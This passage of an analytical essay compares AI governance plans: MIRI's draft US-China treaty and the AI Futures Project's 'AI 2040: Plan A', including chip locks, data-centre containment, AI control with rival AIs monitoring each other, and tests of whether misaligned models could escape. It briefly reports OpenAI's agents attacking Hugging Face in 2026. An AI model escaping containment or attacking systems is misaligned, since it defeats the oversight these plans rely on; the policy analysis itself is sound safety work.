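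Nearly all of the draft aims to prevent breakdown. It doesn't require any government to pay for alignment research, though the staged plan in the appendix includes funding for safety research. It also lets the technical body permit some training for safety evaluations. A clause committing the parties to spend a fixed sum on alignment each year would be far easier to write than the inspection rules and would partly answer Landau-Taylor.

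If the treaty broke down, the outcome would not necessarily be fatal, because countries would start racing again from where they had stopped, perhaps with better theory and laws. But a sudden return to racing could also be more dangerous than the original race if there were more chips and several governments were convinced that their rivals had a head start.

### An act or a process

The treaty is a process by the usual definitions. It would involve two governments, an international body, chip makers, inspectors and informers, and the plan builds up from hotlines to information exchanges to limits on training. Under Article XII, states rather than companies would hold any weapons that destroy hardware, as Critch wanted.

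The draft treaty also has features of a pivotal act. The dangerous part of the change happens when two governments agree to it, and a treaty that only one of them signs achieves very little. Article XII permits a targeted version of melting the GPUs. The treaty and the act both aim to keep everyone from training a stronger AI until somebody lets development resume. The stricter definition counts delay as pivotal only if it comes with a way to use the extra years. The draft meets that definition if one accepts stages five and six as more than a wish.

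MIRI now wants governments to stop AI companies. In 2017 it expected a careful AGI project to end the danger, and in December 2022 Bensinger advised AI companies to aim for a pivotal act. A MIRI employee has described the organisation's big research effort of 2020 and 2021 as the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing, and has listed the governance team and the book as the main recent results of its funding. The change is consistent with *AGI Ruin*, which always allowed for a worldwide halt as an exception, but MIRI now places more hope in that exception relative to a safe AGI project.

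The draft treaty is evidence against the claim that collective routes are vague by nature, since it has fifty pages of articles and annexes and comes from the objectors' own institute. But the 2022 complaint about people who recommend actions to institutions they can't influence now applies to MIRI, which has little influence over Washington or Beijing. Yudkowsky also told Critch to get a ban on gain-of-function research before trying anything harder. MIRI's treaty is harder to get than that ban, and its supporters haven't gotten the ban either.

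### Whether it could happen

The most common criticism is that governments would never agree, and Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 the leaders of both countries were not worried enough. MIRI replies that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a popular movement, or officials who come to understand the danger could change it quickly. This resembles the hope that objectors criticise in others, but MIRI has drafted a treaty for officials to use when that moment comes. It has also listed steps they can take before then, such as tracking chips, opening hotlines and paying for research on chips that can report how their owners use them. The paper cites an estimate of two to five years for developing such chips.

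The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a modest test of this hope. In response, the American and Chinese governments have done little more together than take steps towards a hotline, which belongs to the second of MIRI's stages. The shock that MIRI is waiting for would have to be much larger but still survivable.

Another objection is that countries outside the agreement would overtake those that stop, and that fear of this would keep everyone from signing. MIRI answers that a coalition doesn't need to include every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works if both governments see superintelligence as a common threat, but they would remain rivals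 if either saw it as a weapon.

Critics also fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it would concentrate AI chips in a few places and require lists of researchers. The drafters accept that it could, but think a race is worse because it might give one to ten people control of an aligned superintelligence. This reply should persuade someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, but it is odd coming from MIRI, which expects that a superintelligence built soon would not obey anyone.

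The supporter of Plan A who disliked the research ban also reported that this sort of arrangement often broke down in war games. The results of war games depend on their rules and players, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to take a figure like 2% a year seriously, and perhaps to consider it optimistic. The same person complained that MIRI's plan had no proper exit from the halt. A defender of the treaty replied that its governing body could approve further development if researchers made a convincing case for safety, and that a more specific exit plan would be pretence because the people deciding then will know more. The critic answered that this would return the world to Plan A, where AIs become more capable as developers make the case for each step.

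The draft may also be out of date. MIRI claimed in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". Its limits apply to training, because MIRI assumed that existing models were too weak to do much AI research by themselves. If models can do that research, inspectors would have to monitor what the models on every large cluster are working on, which is far more invasive and may be impossible. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI systems were already helping to build their successors. A government that wanted to adopt the draft now would probably have to rewrite the draft's rules on running existing models before signing.

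## Plan A: a worked-out agreement between the United States and China

MIRI explained in detail how governments could stop AI development, but only briefly how they would restart it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has tried to work out the whole route from a first agreement to a safe superintelligence. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, the United States and China let AI improve under joint limits, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group's announcement calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments do not act decisively.

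The named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. Critics complained that it offered no practical way to avoid either outcome, as Mowshowitz recalled in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

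Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the new one is written so that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The scenario therefore has to show why China would accept the deal, but it assumes that America would offer it.

They kept correcting the scenario until at least late September, according to the company blog Timewell (2026), so some of the July figures that Alexander and others quote may have changed.

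### Finding and locking the chips

In the story, several alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convince American officials that they can't control AI while racing China. The president proposes a joint regime. China agrees because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if one side cheats as hard as it can. The two governments begin by taking joint control of new chips, which only a few companies design or make. Then they look for existing chips, most of which are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Sales records lead to many of the rest. Plan A estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of the total. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

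Alexander lists the main rules in a later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. A data centre that trains AIs would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it runs the code it claims to run. Much of the equipment for this proof does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. The first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

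Eventually the chips would carry an off-switch that either government could use. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a possible design in which each chip contains thousands of small circuits that check for a digitally signed licence and stop unauthorised use. An attacker who breaks a few circuits gains nothing. The chip also generates random numbers, which prevent anyone from reusing an old licence. Two governments could share control of such a chip if every licence needed both signatures. Alexander concedes that the technology might not be ready in time, and the governments would then start with cruder switches.

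Plan A proposes a lock because its deal, unlike MIRI's, lets the number of chips grow enormously. If the deal collapsed, both countries could race with far more compute than before. The lock would let each country disable the other's new chips, knowing that the other would do the same in return. Plan A calls this *mutually assured compute destruction*. It also suggests building data centres in third countries, such as Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones, so that each country could destroy the other's without bombing a nuclear power.

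The agreement would not cover ordinary phones and computers. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that a cheat would have to link about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. China might conceivably enlist that many devices, but not in secret. The largest successful attempt to train an AI across scattered sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialized AI chips. This safety margin would shrink if an AI boom greatly increased the production of consumer hardware. If production were heading for about twice its present level, Plan A would have governments cap it with tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that nobody can train AI on them.

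### A ceiling that rises, then a pause

From the early 2030s, today's AI companies would train stronger models inside the inspected data centres. Both countries would set the same ceiling on capability and raise it at the same rate. People everywhere could use the resulting AIs, and other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access and a share of the wealth.

Companies would also have to publish their research. They would not have to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, but any company with as much compute could use the published methods to build something comparable. After 2030 the two governments would no longer let companies release the weights of new models, because nobody can add safeguards to a model that anyone can download and alter.

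A drawback of publishing research is that a hidden project can read it too. Plan A therefore aims to get most progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a hidden project can quickly copy a published method but not a data centre. In its worked example of cheating, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

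In the mid-2030s, the countries pause AI capabilities at about the level of the best human experts. Safety then depends mostly on *control*, keeping AIs from doing harm even if they try to. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves, AIs from rival companies monitor each other's work, and humans investigate anything suspicious. Billions of AIs work on alignment under these restrictions.

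Once everybody is very certain that the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse if a leader ordered a nuclear war for no reason. The AIs then decide when it is safe to build superintelligence, and Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

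This end state is more definite than MIRI's, though many people would hate it. One LessWrong commenter called handing over to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". The handover also resembles a pivotal act, because a powerful AI would permanently end the danger from reckless people. But under the plan, governments would agree to it after a decade of public argument, and no company would do it alone.

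### What would justify raising the ceiling

Until the pause, Plan A has a fairly good test of whether it is working. Inspectors can ask whether an AI could escape from its data centre if it tried. Researchers can build deliberately misaligned models under guard, see how well they hack and manipulate people, and let teams of humans and AIs attack the security. If the attackers start to succeed, the ceiling on AI capabilities is too high or the security is too weak. Most of the other proposals have no comparable test, because their supporters can learn very little from a year without a disaster.

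The test leaves open who decides. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AIs learn on the job. This would be very valuable, but regulators approve a model by testing it before release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody tested. Chinese regulators see no problem, and American ones want a ban. The president telephones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell. Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts it too. In time, every country bans the practices that most countries, “weighted by bargaining clout”, consider unsafe.

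The most thorough criticism of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), argues that it is half a deal. The plan explains at length how each country can see and destroy the other's chips, but it proposes no procedure for deciding what companies may do with them. Countries sign agreements partly to replace shows of strength with rules, as the World Trade Organization does when it settles disputes, and the paper asks whether the plan's writers instead want “a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis”.

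Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. He thought that even open research, compute destruction and case-by-case bargaining would be a big improvement on the present. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) argues for such an approach on the grounds that people could “learn what's scary and stop doing that”.

Kokotajlo is probably right about the present, but the critic has found a gap in the plan. Both governments must agree to raise the ceiling, so if they disagree, it presumably stays where it is. But a company can apparently use a new training technique unless the governments agree to ban it. In the 2031 episode, Xi gives way. If he hadn't, the Americans would have had to accept a technique they believed unsafe or start destroying chips. A rule that suspended a disputed technique for six months, for instance,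 would give them a third choice.

The decision to hand over power in 2040 is harder, because no containment will hold a superintelligence. It depends on whether the AIs would want to do harm rather than whether they could, and the attackers who tested the containment can't determine that. Researchers would hope to design a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned. Nate Soares doubts that they would get that far. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers, when the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

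### Why the authors don't want to wait longer

Plan A recommends moving as fast as safety allows, mainly because the deal may not last. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms held for a few decades, while the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.

If the deal began in 2029 and had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, like MIRI's treaty in the earlier example, it would have about an 80% chance of lasting until 2040. A 25-year halt with the same yearly risk would have a 60% chance of lasting its full term. If the yearly risk were 10%, the deal's chance of reaching 2040 would fall to 31%. Nobody knows the yearly risk, but it matters much more than the choice between 11 years and 25.

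The hidden chips are another reason for haste. By Plan A's calculations, a country that kept back 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds in this scenario below 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader objected that China would gain merely by slowing America down. But the ceiling slows China's open projects too, so that gain is more a reason to join the deal than to cheat on it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), by one of the plan's authors, treats the deal's breakdown as a bigger and more neglected risk than covert projects.

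A breakdown could also do more harm under Plan A than under a halt. If MIRI's treaty collapsed in 2036, companies would resume with roughly today's AIs. If Plan A collapsed in the same year, both countries would have AIs as good as the best human scientists and several years of published research. Destroying the chips would slow both countries down, but they would still have the research.

It is also doubtful that the threat to destroy chips would prevent a collapse. The critic compared it with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar shows clearly when somebody has launched missiles. Nothing comparable detects an approaching AI disaster, and experts disagree. A government might also close the locks for other reasons. If China came to depend less on AI chips than America did, it could gain by crippling both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might worry about what an unstable American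 president would do with the locks.

### Whether both countries would want it

Plan A's case for Chinese consent depends on China being behind. The critic thinks America is perhaps eight months ahead in AI, but that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. China may therefore not believe that eight months would decide anything. Kokotajlo accepted that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but replied that it would strengthen America's, because whoever is falling behind has more reason to want one.

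That reply does not settle the case in which each government believes it is winning and so neither wants a tie. Mowshowitz discussed a similar deadlock, in which China refuses any deal that confirms American superiority and America insists on staying ahead. He thought there might be no terms both would accept, but added that many treaties looked impossible until there was a strong enough reason for them.

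Plan A's main answer is that the gains are large enough to share. In its scenario, AI makes the American economy grow so fast that the government pays every citizen $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Such growth could also leave one country far behind. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times the size of the second after ten years. So the two countries also agree to confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both can inspect. Mowshowitz found these growth figures too optimistic, but thought the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the safety measures. It is less clear that China and the United States would still consent, since the prospect of enormous wealth is what would make a compromise easy.

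### Who could read what

Critics say Plan A would create a surveillance state. Alexander answers that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and databases of sales, and that this has not created a dystopia. He guesses that the rules would move the AI chip industry from around the median to the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation. He notes that the Trump administration introduced several similar chip rules in January 2026, six months before Plan A, and hardly anyone protested.

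This is a good defence of the rules on factories and buyers, but the critic was more worried about what the inspectors could read. As the critic describes the verification system, governments would have physical access to the plain text of whatever passes through the monitored chips. By the 2030s, that would include most business, engineering and politics.

The plan includes promises not to keep records of consumers' conversations, but it caps the compute for consumer AI with a full promise at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker promise, under which the company keeps only some conversations, covers up to 100 million, and use without any promise can grow to 100 billion. If compute filled all three limits, about one chip in a million would be covered by the full promise. The plan has elaborate measures to keep countries from leaving the deal, but hardly any to make governments keep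 these promises. "They have a hope, which is not a plan," the critic wrote. Yudkowsky's side has long said the same about collective routes in general.

Companies already read some conversations. Alexander mentions that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. One commenter replied that the American government currently has to ask a company for its records and give a reason, but hardware access would let it look without asking. Kokotajlo conceded that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. He also asked whether surveillance would be any better if one country or company won the race.

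### The half that governments might adopt

Plan A aims for power to be widely spread. Alexander reports its forecast that, if governments followed the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute in 2035. The published research would then let all of them build AIs about as good as the leader's.

Alexander is less hopeful about this. He warns that a less idealistic government could ban open weights but forget to make companies publish their research, adopting the part of the plan that concentrates power without the part that spreads it. A commenter argued more generally that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people who carry it out keep the power, and that they will always prefer that one. Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that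 several governments sharing it, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one dictator.

Greenblatt, by contrast, considers it an advantage that the plan is “reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation”, because verification and openness alone would help a lot. But the benefit depends on which part governments adopt. Verifying each other's data centres would give them less reason to race even if they did nothing else, whereas a ban on open weights alone would protect the leading companies from competition. Putting the measures in one law, under which the ban would lapse if companies stopped publishing, could lower this risk. A government could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

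### What would start it

In Plan A's scenario, the plan stays outside the Overton window until 2028 or 2029. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, the candidates propose increasingly bold measures, and the new president chooses the plan in 2029. Plan A does not claim that this is likely. Kokotajlo argued to Axios, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, that the right policy is worth recommending even to people who will probably ignore it.

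Plan A forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, and the equipment for verification takes one or two years to prepare. If governments waited until 2029 to start work on it, it would be ready in 2030 or 2031, which may be too late. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, adds that AIs could eventually help to enforce the agreement, but will still be weak at this when the deal has to begin. So the most useful thing to do now is to develop the equipment before the shock. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. Plan A also calls for companies to limit the gap between the AIs they use themselves and those they release to the public.

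They argue for publishing early because officials in a crisis will need something prepared, but those officials may not read the scenario. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians would finish a text that discusses trade between AIs that never communicate. Another asked in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* (2026) how the recommendations would become laws, a question the scenario leaves mostly to its wise president.

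Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested making the shock less vague. People who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't could agree now on a list of events, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and promise to take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happen by a certain date. Both sides should accept, because each expects to be right. Ramez Naam, who called the plan's proposals “profoundly authoritarian”, has similarly said that he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a very fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs with plausibly antisocial aims.

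Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since people have crossed many supposed red lines with little thought. That is a fair worry, but even a non-binding list would be useful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that Plan A came out, and with a list, critics could at least have argued about whether it covered the attack.

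### A specified plan and a feasible one

Soares, who had complained about vague collective plans, called the scenario the "best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen spelled out", but doubted that it would work as written. He thought that trying it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut AI down completely, which he believed had a better chance. His remaining objection is about whether people can solve alignment in the time and with the methods that the plan provides.

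Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2022 success stories, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that the best available plan for a very hard problem would look like that. This is a sound reply to people who want a better plan, but it does not raise the low probability of success.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) explains why more detail would not make the agreement much more politically feasible. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a country a reason to keep accepting the rules when its leaders, technology and relative strength have changed. The two governments must also trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying.

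The detail in Plan A helps in one way. It reduces a general hope that politicians will act wisely to a few particular hopes, such as an American president who makes an offer around 2029 and a Chinese government that prefers a tie. People can watch for these and prepare for them. They still can't make either government agree, but they can work out what an agreement would require and who would have to approve it.

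### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, where Shlegeris also works, suggested a different way to plan in October 2025, nine months before the publication of *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) matched plans to how much political will there might be, and so to how much time there would be for safety work.

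| Plan | Who has the will to act | Time for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on alignment, then hand over quickly to AIs, perhaps in a “janky” way |
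| D | A small team inside a company | Hardly any | Use a limited share of the company's compute to reduce the risk |

His framework also includes a Plan E for situations with even less political will. The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for similar alternatives. Its Plan B includes sabotaging China's AI projects, its Plan D is the current race, and it adds a Plan S for shutting everything down.

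Greenblatt's set of plans is a good answer to the demand for one plan. People who ask for the plan usually have a single actor in mind, but a president, a company's board and a researcher with some spare compute can do very different things. Greenblatt gives each of them something to do that doesn't depend on the others behaving better than they are likely to. The set also shows why a reasonable person might work on a plan that will probably never happen, since that work can reduce risk as much as work on a likelier plan. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of enough political will for Plan A, and that good preparation would then reduce the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 20%. Preparing lowers the overall risk by three percentage points. If there is a 50% chance that only Plan D is possible, and good technical work would then reduce the risk from 60% to 54%, that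 work also lowers the overall risk by three points.

However, only the most demanding plans will come close to ending the acute risk period. A small team that makes one company's AI safer does nothing about other companies' AI, which is the problem Yudkowsky started from. Greenblatt's less demanding plans are meant to improve the odds when nobody can stop the race, and someone who wants the danger to end will not accept them as substitutes.

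The framework also treats political will as a single quantity, although people with equally strong will can want different policies. The LessWrong commenter who hated the idea of a handover thought that recent momentum favoured Plan S much more than Plan A, and asked why campaigners shouldn't use it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, although many voters dislike the companies and the president may already have the legal authority to do it. Either outcome would take as much will as Plan A. A frightened public in 2029 might prefer the simplest of the three, and seizing the companies is easier to explain to voters than a joint ceiling on capability.
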